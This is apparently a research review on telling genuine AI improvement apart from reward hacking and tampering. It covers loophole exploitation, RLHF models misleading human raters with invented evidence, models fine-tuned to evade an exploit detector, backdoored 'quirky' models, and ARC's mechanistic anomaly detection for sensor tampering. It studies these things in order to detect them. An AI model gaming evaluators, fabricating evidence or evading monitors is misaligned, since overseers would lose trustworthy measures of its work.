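Wang and colleagues planted several loopholes in training tasks. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. Models trained on these tasks often wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the loophole, so a second language model reading it had little evidence of the exploit. TRACE doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning, which makes it attractive for testing models that outperform their evaluators.

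In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts that all contained a leaked answer, then tested it with and without the leak. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training problems had a loophole, TRACE still reached more than 0.8.

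But TRACE would probably flag a solver that needs little reasoning. Suppose an expert model finds the answer at once, then writes a page of checks. It can answer correctly wherever its reasoning is cut off, so its TRACE score is about 1, the same as for a model that copied a leaked answer.

The threshold makes this worse for improving models. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores above the same model's average before training. They assume that the untrained model didn't cheat, and they treat its average as the normal effort for the easiest problems. If hard problems later became easier for the model than those had been, its responses would be flagged even though it had improved without cheating.

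This didn't happen in their experiments, where the scores of honestly trained models stayed low throughout training. But a low score means those models still needed most of their reasoning to reach an answer, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a model good enough to solve the problems with much less.

Wang and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They designed TRACE for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and they note that a model that can solve a task straight away may write its reasoning after the fact. They also warn that "overthinking" (continuing to reason after reaching the answer) can raise the score. As a remedy, they propose measuring how much the score rises on questions known to have no loophole, but they haven't tested this. It should help a fast solver that isn't exploiting a loophole, because its score would rise on those questions too. The clean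 questions would need to be about as hard as the suspicious ones.

Wang and colleagues' method for labeling their examples separates the two cases more directly. For leaked answers, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. A model that copies the hint then gets the problem wrong, while one that solved it quickly should still get it right. This requires knowing where the leak is, but TRACE can help to find it. When Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and showed both groups to a language model, the language model correctly identified the planted problem numbers. If testers treat a high TRACE score only as a reason to look for a leaked answer and replace it with a wrong one, a model that solves problems quickly without exploiting a leak is tested again rather than wrongly labeled as cheating.

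## Which exploits pass the tests?

An invariance test catches an exploit only if the perturbation stops the exploit from working. Suppose a model supports a wrong answer with an invented citation. Turning the answer's bullet points into paragraphs leaves the citation in place, so a judge that accepted it the first time will probably accept it again. If the answer deserves 0.3, the judge might give it 0.80 as written, 0.79 after reformatting and 0.75 after a paraphrase. The Evaluator Stress Test would then measure a format sensitivity of 0.01 and a content sensitivity of 0.05, so G would be about 0.17. That is far below the threshold of 0.6, so the answer would pass even though the judge overrated it by half the scale.

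### How many get through

Akter and colleagues tried their test on stable exploits like this one. They built 150 cases each of confident hallucination, sycophantic agreement (telling users they are right) and fabricated citations, and three people verified them. The table shows the share of exploits each system caught, with format-dependent exploits for comparison.

| System | Fabricated citations | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Format exploits |
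|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test alone | 18.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% | 76.4% |
| Correlation tracker alone | 71.4% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| Full system | 74.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 79.1% |

Akter and colleagues claim only that the stress test detects exploits of format, and they expected it to do badly on sycophantic answers. Even so, its detection rates are very low. In the main experiments, the test falsely flagged 6.2% of genuine answers, so it is only about twice as likely to flag a sycophantic answer as a genuine one.

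Whether an exploit passes an invariance test depends on what the test changes. The stress test changes the finished answer. A tester could catch some of the sycophancy by instead changing the question so that the user states the opposite opinion, then checking whether the model still agrees with the user. This would probably work less well for the invented citation, since the model may invent one however the user phrases the question.

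Acting on the test's flags helps at first, but it also changes which exploits remain. When Akter and colleagues used their system's warnings during training to penalise format, vary the judge or filter the data, the model's win rate in human comparisons rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. Suppose that 80 of 100 exploits depend on format and 20 are stable. A test that catches 76% of the first kind and 15% of the second leaves about 19 format exploits and 17 stable ones, all of which have passed the test. The stable share has risen from a fifth to almost half.

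A model may also learn to evade the test. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models with access to a description of the test and told them to keep gaming the judge while staying invariant under the perturbations. The test then caught 68.7% of exploits, down from 78.6%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. That is a moderate loss, and the models evidently didn't find exploits as stable as the ones the researchers built by hand. Long training with the test's result as part of the reward would be a harder trial.

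### What the correlation tracker needs

The correlation tracker raises an alarm when the fall in correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is more than two standard deviations above the average fall. In the summarisation runs, GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth.

The tracker's success on stable exploits is largely due to its human raters. Computing the correlation at the eighth checkpoint requires human ratings of answers from that checkpoint, and Akter and colleagues collected human labels at all ten checkpoints in their experiments. They nevertheless write that their system needs no further human labels after an initial calibration.

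Two sets of scores can also be correlated without agreeing. In the made-up example below, a judge's scores for four answers stay at 5, 6, 7 and 9 while the true quality and the human ratings change.

| Situation | True quality | Human ratings | Correlation with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1 |
| The last answer is an exploit, and the raters notice | 5, 6, 7, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 4 | −0.38 |
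| The last answer is a real improvement that the raters can't follow | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5, 6, 7, 4 | −0.38 |
| The last answer is an exploit, and it fools the raters too | 5, 6, 7, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1 |
| Every answer is an exploit worth three extra points, and the raters notice | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 |

The tracker works as intended in the second row. In the third, it raises the same alarm about an excellent answer because the raters can no longer recognize how good the model's answers are. The tester sees the same numbers in both rows, so again no threshold can tell the two cases apart. If the exploit fools the raters as well as the judge, the tracker raises no alarm.

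The last row is a problem even with perfect raters, because the tracker uses a correlation, which doesn't change when the judge adds the same amount to every answer's score. If a model fabricates citations in all its answers and gains about the same number of points each time, the correlation may hardly change. Akter and colleagues argue that the tracker detects any exploit that survives their perturbations, because such an exploit must drive the judge's scores away from the true quality. The fabricated citations do drive the scores away, but the tracker may still miss them. Comparing the average scores as well would fix this, provided the raters can still recognise the exploit.

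Three annotators had verified the cases in the trial of stable exploits, so people could recognise these exploits. The catch rates of 67% to 71% are weak evidence about exploits that people would miss.

For code, hidden tests can replace human raters if someone can write good tests for the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 writes Python programs and the two best from each batch seed the next. Half of a program's score comes from visible tests and half from a language-model judge. A program counts as gaming if it scores at least 0.8 but fails a hidden set of tests. A program with full marks from the judge could reach 0.8 while failing 40% of the visible tests.

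### When people believe the wrong answer

The best-known experiment on exploits that fool people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

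In their first task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. They trained one model with a reward model made for this task and another with a general one based on the public's preferences between chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

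Wen and colleagues then had people judge whether answers from before and after training were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a story and ten minutes for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
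| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely improved. On the story questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. One model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing.

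The programming results show how an exploit can pass tests that the model has never seen. The evaluators could write and run their own tests. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of these, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator accepted the trained model's version, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%. Running more tests of the same simple kind would probably not have helped. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

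Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming results. A detector that reads a model's internal activations was hardly better than guessing on these programs, though it was nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

Later work casts doubt on how the models learned to do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models scored answers about the stories without seeing the stories, while the language model saw only the beginning of each one. According to GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened versions, about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training could therefore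 hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still reward answers that sounded correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the runs with the task-specific reward or the programming runs, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

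Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper doesn't mention these limits and describes the set-up as standard practice. The story experiments are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

They are still useful for measuring human raters. People accepted many more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them, and a correlation tracker that depended on those people would have counted their mistakes as correct. However, the story experiments still don't include the case that matters most for a model better than its evaluator, in which the model has the full story and the reward model does not. Neither had it in the original runs, and both had it in the corrected runs.

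### A rule that survives renaming

Renaming the trains has the same limit, even though it comes with a proof. The proof shows that any rule that fits the given trains without using their names will pass, even one that explains nothing. Suppose the first eastbound train has a short red car and a long blue one, the second has three green cars, and no westbound train matches either description. A model can write that a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or if it has three green cars, and so on until it has described every eastbound train.

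This is still a list of trains, but it identifies them by description instead of by name. Renaming doesn't change attributes such as "red" and "short", so the list also gets full marks on the renamed puzzle. The shortcut counts that Helff and colleagues report therefore include only rules that depend on names, and the total number of rules that fit the puzzle without explaining it could be higher.

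Models do write rules like this. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) gave language models logic puzzles made of several small worlds, each with up to 12 objects. Some objects are labeled, and the model must write one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. The formulas can't refer to objects by name, so they would all survive renaming the objects.

Batzoglou tested each formula that solved its puzzle on five new worlds, labelled using the formula used to build the puzzle. GPT-5.4's short formulas, at most one symbol longer than the original, matched the labels in 92.6% of the new worlds. Its longer formulas matched only 24.8%. Many of the longer formulas divide the objects into cases that happen to fit the worlds shown in the puzzle.

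Hard puzzles might have caused both the longer formulas and the worse results, so Batzoglou also compared different models' solutions to the same puzzle. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds, while bloated ones matched 12.5%. Bloated formulas were also common. GPT-5.2 solved 43.7% of the 375 puzzles in this part of the benchmark, but more than half of its solutions were over 25 symbols longer than the original formula.

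In a small pilot, Batzoglou also renamed every symbol in 30 puzzles and had two models solve them again. The number solved rose from 20 to 22 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 12 to 10 for Gemini 3. A tester with only GPT-5.2's results would have seen no sign of a problem.

It is debatable whether a bloated formula is an exploit or just a poor attempt, since the model may have looked for a general rule and failed to find one. The score is misleading either way, because the checker gives full marks to a formula that explains almost nothing.

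Counting symbols helps, so *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), which proposes a new search method for the same puzzles, reports the length of each formula. But a strict limit on length would also reject some good rules. Grok 4's longer formulas still matched 41.1% of the new worlds, and Batzoglou points out that the original formula isn't necessarily the shortest correct one. New worlds are a more direct test, but they need correct labels. Batzoglou could get these from the benchmark's own formulas, while a scientist with a new theory would have to run an experiment.

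### When more perturbations can't help

A natural response to a miss is to try more perturbations, and often that works. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case from number theory where it never does, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. It concerns the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. The tester picks a smaller whole number a and checks whether

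aⁿ = a (mod n),

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. A prime passes whatever a is, so changing a is a perturbation that shouldn't affect the result.

For most numbers, trying a second value of a is enough to correct a mistake. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but it passes when a = 2. It fails when a = 3 because the remainder is 168 instead of 3.

The number 561 is not prime, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every a, so a tester would never find a failure by trying more values. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponent p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If one of the primes does divide a, both leave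 a remainder of 0. All three primes therefore divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and so does their product, 561.

Numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. There are 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so a random number that keeps passing is almost certainly prime. But Christiano points out that this may not hold for a number found by a search. No prime above 100 is a multiple of 3, but a computer that searches for one using the Fermat test with every value of a will return 561. Optimising a model against a fixed set of perturbations could produce stable exploits in the same way, even if they are rare among ordinary answers.

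The Miller–Rabin test exposes 561 by using the steps on the way to a⁵⁶⁰. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. This is because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the two factors. With a = 2, the powers modulo 561 are

2⁵⁶⁰ = 1,  2²⁸⁰ = 1,  2¹⁴⁰ = 67.

Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67 must be a square root of 1 modulo 561 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). But 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime. The choice of a still matters a little, because 561 passes the test for 10 of the 560 possible values.

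The new test depends on a fact about primes that the Fermat test doesn't use. ARC more broadly wants to know whether we can always distinguish two different mechanisms that produce the same result, and for primes it turned out to be possible. But Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the stronger one automatically, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a robust one in the 1970s.

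The invented citation also needs a different kind of test. Reformatting the answer won't show whether the cited source exists, but a tester can quickly find out by looking it up.

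## Can anomaly detection tell an unfamiliar success from tampering?

A tester who uses perturbations has to guess in advance what an exploit depends on, but anomaly detection doesn't require that guess. The tester collects examples known to be good, describes what they have in common, and flags anything that doesn't fit. This can catch an exploit that nobody has thought of, but it may also flag a new kind of improvement.

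### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Researchers in network intrusion detection faced this problem early. A detector can look for the signatures of known attacks, or it can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used the second kind, although it had been studied extensively. Part of their answer is a "semantic gap". The detector flags abnormal traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Normal traffic varies so much that many alerts are for harmless activity, and what counts as harmless can depend on a site's own rules.

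New York taxi records show the same gap. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) ran a detector on 5,000 trips. One of the clearest anomalies was a $220 fare for a 45-second ride that covered no distance, which may have been fraud. Another was a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile ride, but $52 was the official flat fare for Kennedy airport. The detector correctly flagged both fares as departures from the usual calculation, but it couldn't distinguish the suspicious fare from the one that matched an official rate.

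The detector separates false records from real but unusual events, which is close to separating exploits from improvements. It does this by checking whether an unusual value is consistent with the values it affects. For example, the distance of a ride affects the fare, and the fare affects the total. If somebody records the wrong fare, it will fit neither the distance nor the total. If the driver really charged an odd fare, it won't fit the distance but will match the total.

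This works only if something depends on the suspicious value. If nothing does, then under Suhr and colleagues' assumptions, no amount of data can separate a false record from a real change. A judge's mark is often the last step of an evaluation, so a surprising mark can't be checked this way until somebody uses the work and records what happens. The method also treats one fault as more likely than several at once, so someone who falsified both the fare and the total could make the false fare look real.

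### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at why a model produces an output rather than how unusual the output is. Christiano proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check the answer.

In one thought experiment, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show if an AI carries out a given plan. The owner wants plans that keep the diamond safe, but a plan that feeds the cameras an old picture leads to the same prediction as one that protects the diamond.

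Christiano starts with training examples in which the diamond appeared safe because it was. In those cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an object that hasn't changed, which he calls the normal reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture also stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that could trace the reason through the model's calculation would flag the swap even though the predicted pictures look ordinary.

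A strange input is therefore acceptable if the model handles it in the usual way. This may help with unfamiliar improvements, but it requires a way to determine which reasons are normal. Christiano assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the training cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases might then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

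Suppose ε is 1%, and the diamond appeared safe in two vaults for these reasons:

| Reason the diamond appeared safe | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| A guard stopped the thief | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| The camera froze on an old picture | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In vault A, the detector flags frozen cameras because it can leave them out and still explain 99.9% of the cases. It doesn't flag the guard's success, because the other reasons explain only 95.1%. The guard does nothing different in vault B, but thieves are less common there, so the other reasons explain 99.5% of the cases and the detector flags the guard's success as well.

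Christiano considers mistakes like this manageable if ε is small enough. He is more worried about good reasons that never occurred in training. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence will look as abnormal as tampering.

### A cure that has never worked before

A commenter called Vaniver argued that the important cases typically involve an unfamiliar success. If an AI designs a drug for a cancer that nobody has been able to cure, there are no earlier cures to show what it looks like when the drug works for the normal reason.

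Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. The drug can keep her healthy in a completely new way, but the link from her health to the picture should be the same as for any healthy person, with light reflecting off her and reaching the camera. If someone has replaced the video, that link has changed.

The same reply would allow a model to use any method, as long as the score still depends on quality in the usual way. This works well for a stopwatch but less well for a judge. A judge normally gives a proof a high mark because it can follow the steps. If it can't follow a new proof, it can't give a high mark for that reason, even if the proof is correct. The unfamiliar method has then changed how the score depends on quality, as well as how the model produced the proof.

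Vaniver also doubted that the reply would apply to a design for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. People have seen many healthy patients but never a working Dyson sphere, so there is no normal reason for one to look finished.

Even the second link can be hard to define. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher who became sceptical of its approach, describes a case where a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show a diamond because there is one, but the events that led to that image are unlike anything in training. The former researcher finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as normal and still flag tampering as abnormal.

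People at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but disagreed about how strange a case would have to be to trigger one. The former researcher expected alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others expected them only for more outlandish events. They couldn't settle the question because they had no working algorithm. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, discussed the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem in an interview with Filan (2023).

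### Could tampering count as normal?

The detector could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real theft. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, suggested that a model might have an odd concept of a diamond that matches the human one in training but not in some new situation. The explanation that worked in training would then still apply, so the detector would not flag the theft.

Christiano answers that the detector tries many partial explanations and flags the theft if any of them covers the training cases but not the theft, even if others cover both. He gives the example of a model that always decides whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and in training always decides to tell the truth. A partial explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" accounts for all the training behaviour but not for a later lie, so the detector flags the lie.

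The same procedure makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an honest model always checks whether a standard method will work, and in training the method always works. A partial explanation can replace that check with a fixed rule, "use the standard method". When the model is later given a problem that needs a new method, this explanation fails in the same way as it did for the lie.

Kumar also objected that the approach was unfalsifiable, because it seemed to define what a model knows by the explanations the detector can find. Christiano replied that researchers could plant exploits and check whether a finished method detected them. Researchers have since tested simpler detectors this way.

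### Removing part of the plan

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that a tamperer usually has to fool every sensor, while someone protecting the diamond only has to keep it in place.

Suppose the vault has a camera, and the diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures its weight. If a clever defence works, the diamond's presence causes both readings. If a robber fakes both, each reading comes from a separate act. Christiano's post suggests tracing the two readings back to the point where their causes meet. A new defence would come before that point, so it could be very strange without being mistaken for tampering.

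In a later version of the idea, the tester perturbs the AI's plan by removing part of it, then uses the predictive model to estimate what the sensors would show. What remains of an honest plan may fail to protect the diamond, but both sensors should then show that it is gone. If the plan involves tampering, the remaining part may fool only one sensor. The table shows how this might work for three invented plans.

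| Full plan | Part removed | Camera | Pressure plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the robber's nanobots | The order to fire | Empty vault | No weight |
| Take the diamond, fake the picture and put a stone on the plate | The stone | Diamond | No weight |
| Stop a robber who also attacks the sensors, and protect both sensors | The defence of the diamond and the camera | Diamond | No weight |

The nanobot defence passes because the sensors agree that the diamond is gone. The tester doesn't need to have seen nanobots or understand how they work, because the test compares the plan only with incomplete versions of itself. Unlike most invariance tests, this one makes a harmful change and checks whether the measurements still agree, so it doesn't need an equivalence audit.

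Anomaly detection needs more than one measurement, or one detailed enough for its parts to be inconsistent. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) notes that a single yes-or-no reading is not enough, though one video may be. By the same reasoning, a single score out of ten would not be enough. The paper suggests that this extra structure makes tampering easier to detect than other things a model might know, but calls this quite speculative.

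The former ARC researcher thinks the idea is clever but sees four weaknesses, one of which is that nobody has worked out how to remove part of a plan that people can't read. A tester can delete some of the sentences from a plan written in English, but may have to delete or scramble parts at random if the plan is a long list of numbers inside a neural network. The researcher considers such experiments promising but doesn't see how ARC's work on explanations would help with them.

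Another weakness is the large number of incomplete plans. A plan with 20 steps has more than a million subsets, although an efficient search might not have to try them all.

Delegation is harder to deal with. If the AI hires someone to fake both sensors, removing the hiring from the plan leaves neither sensor faked, so they don't contradict each other. ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation as well as parts of the plan, such as the fact that the helper will fake the camera. But an honest defence also depends on background facts, such as gravity staying constant, and it isn't clear what sensor readings a model would predict if the tester removed that fact from the explanation.

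The last row of the table shows the fourth weakness. The robber tries to take the diamond and fake the camera and pressure plate readings, while an honest AI protects all three. If the tester removes the defence of the diamond and the camera, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture, but the pressure plate is still protected and correctly shows no weight. The sensors disagree, so the test flags the honest plan. According to the former researcher, ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution. It could matter outside vaults too, since an AI that defends a company's log files against an intruder would fail the test for the same reason.

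ARC's work has since changed, and a researcher there writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that these criticisms miss much of what is now central to it. The current plan is to monitor training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

### Can two mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Mechanistic anomaly detection also assumes that a practical procedure can tell the two reasons apart, which is true in many mathematical examples. Christiano describes a case involving the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc.

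The determinant of a 2×2 matrix can be zero for two different reasons. If the top row is 3, 5 and the bottom row is 0, 0, it is zero because every product includes a zero. If the rows are 2, 3 and 4, 6, it is zero because 2 × 6 happens to equal 3 × 4. We can tell these cases apart by replacing each nonzero number with a new random one. The first determinant stays at zero, while the second almost certainly doesn't. This invariance test separates the two mechanisms without any examples of either.

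On the ARC blog, Christiano put the chance at maybe 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, and he found it odd that a hidden structure could affect a calculation without being detectable. But he thought the odds were against the claim because it would have to hold for every possible calculation, including those in number theory and neural networks. Counterexamples are also hard to look for before anyone has defined a distinct mechanism. The long wait for a better primality test than Fermat's added to his doubts.

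If the claim is false, the consequences go beyond anomaly detection. The earlier argument about identical scores applied to a tester who sees only a judge's marks, but the same limit could apply to one who sees every step of the model's calculation, because no practical procedure would find the difference between success and tampering. Christiano thinks that any approach that must keep working as models improve would have to use some other property of tampering. One option is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier. He expects that, even in fairly pessimistic cases, these problems may be manageable for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems.

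### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors on two small models with planted quirks. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like Bob. In one version of the task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

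The detectors learned what was normal from the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions. They then had to pick out the Bob questions from a set of hard questions with names they hadn't seen. EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, chose this design to see whether detectors still work when the test questions differ from the training questions.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the detectors for some of the tasks. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random Bob question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

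| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | Quirk not learned |

No detector worked on every task with both models. Among detectors that judged each question separately, the best averaged 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. A detector that examined all the test questions together reached 0.94 and 0.79. EleutherAI had reported an average of 0.95 in 2023, but every normal prompt in that experiment used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Varying the names made detection harder on several tasks.

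One detector, similar to an invariance test, repeated each question after suggesting that one answer was "no", then measured how much the model's answer shifted. It averaged 0.51 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. This was only one kind of rewording, but it shows that a model can follow a faulty rule without being unusually sensitive to the question's wording.

The detectors also recognised Bob when his answer was right. On questions where Alice and Bob agreed, the detector that examined all the questions together still reached 0.93 for Mistral. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to flag these cases because Bob used a different method, so a flag isn't evidence of a wrong answer.

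The hard questions are a mild test of harmless novelty, and on some tasks the model's internal activity did differ between hard and easy questions. On the population questions, EleutherAI found that Mistral's activity on hard Alice questions was clearly separate from its activity on easy ones. The science questions had a more extreme shift, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set. That may be why the detectors did little better than guessing on the science questions. But the population questions had a similar reversal, and the detectors still did well on Mistral.

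AUROC doesn't measure how many honest answers a detector would flag in use, because it compares Alice and Bob only on hard questions. Suppose easy Alice questions get anomaly scores of about 1, hard Alice questions about 5, and hard Bob questions about 9. The AUROC is a perfect 1. But a tester who has seen only the easy questions might set the threshold at 2, which would flag every hard Alice question. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would have to fix the threshold in advance and count how often honest answers to hard questions exceed it. That would still test only harder questions and new names, not a new way to get the right answer.

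### Changing the model slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb the model instead of the question or the answer. They make many small random changes to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure the model's loss on its own original output, which shows how far it has moved away from that output. They do this for the suspicious input and for a set of trusted inputs, then calculate

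attribution score(x) = average correlation between the losses on x and the losses on each trusted input.

If a model recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, a change to the part that detects wings will affect its loss on both. If it calls a third photograph an aeroplane because somebody planted a checkerboard pattern in it, the loss on that photograph will rise and fall at different times from the other two. A low score therefore suggests that the model used a different mechanism.

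The method works well on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On image models, its average rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The rating rises when attacks are blocked and falls when accuracy on clean images is lost, and 0.5 means no net benefit. For each detector, Keenan and colleagues used the alarm level that gave the best rating, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

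They also trained a language model to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best alternative reached 0.76. When they trained a model to disguise its internal activity, their method reached 1.00 and the best alternative 0.91. However, their method takes about 12 seconds per input on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the alternatives.

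A version of the method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But Keenan and colleagues used test questions that were as difficult as the trusted ones, so this experiment lacked even the mild novelty of the earlier experiments.

They did test unfamiliar images, but counted it as a success when the method flagged them. For a model trained on ten kinds of everyday object, the method's AUROC was as high as 0.94 on images very unlike those in training. Flagging such images is sensible if the aim is to find inputs the model can't handle, but it would be a false alarm if the model had handled something new correctly. The test couldn't measure how often such false alarms would happen, because none of the model's ten possible answers was right for these images.

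The theory behind the method also gives some reason for concern. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must use weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers, since otherwise ordinary tests would probably expose it. A genuine skill needed only for problems harder than the trusted ones might also use such weights.

Christiano proposed a small simulation that could test this directly. A robot guards a diamond that sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. Researchers could train a detector only on runs in which nobody tries to take the diamond, then test it on honest defences and tampering. If Christiano's worry is right, a detector that looks only for unusual reasons why the diamond appears safe will flag many of the honest defences. A detector that looks for contradictions between the sensors should flag few of them,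 unless the robber attacks the sensors too.

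## Can a weaker evaluator be helped to judge a stronger model?

Anomaly detection is meant to avoid relying on the evaluator's understanding of the work, whereas scalable oversight is meant to extend that understanding. The hope is that someone who can't judge a long piece of work as a whole can still judge small claims about it, and that other models can find the claims that matter.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version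 number without reading the code.

This method is called debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 and proved that a limited judge can settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone. Their proof makes the important assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Debate has one clear advantage over an invariance test because a good objection gives the judge something to check, while a large drop in score doesn't show what is wrong with the work. If a strange proof is correct, a critic who calls one of its steps false is wrong, and the judge may be able to see this by checking that step.

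### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tests a simple form of debate on tasks with known answers. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's solution and argument.

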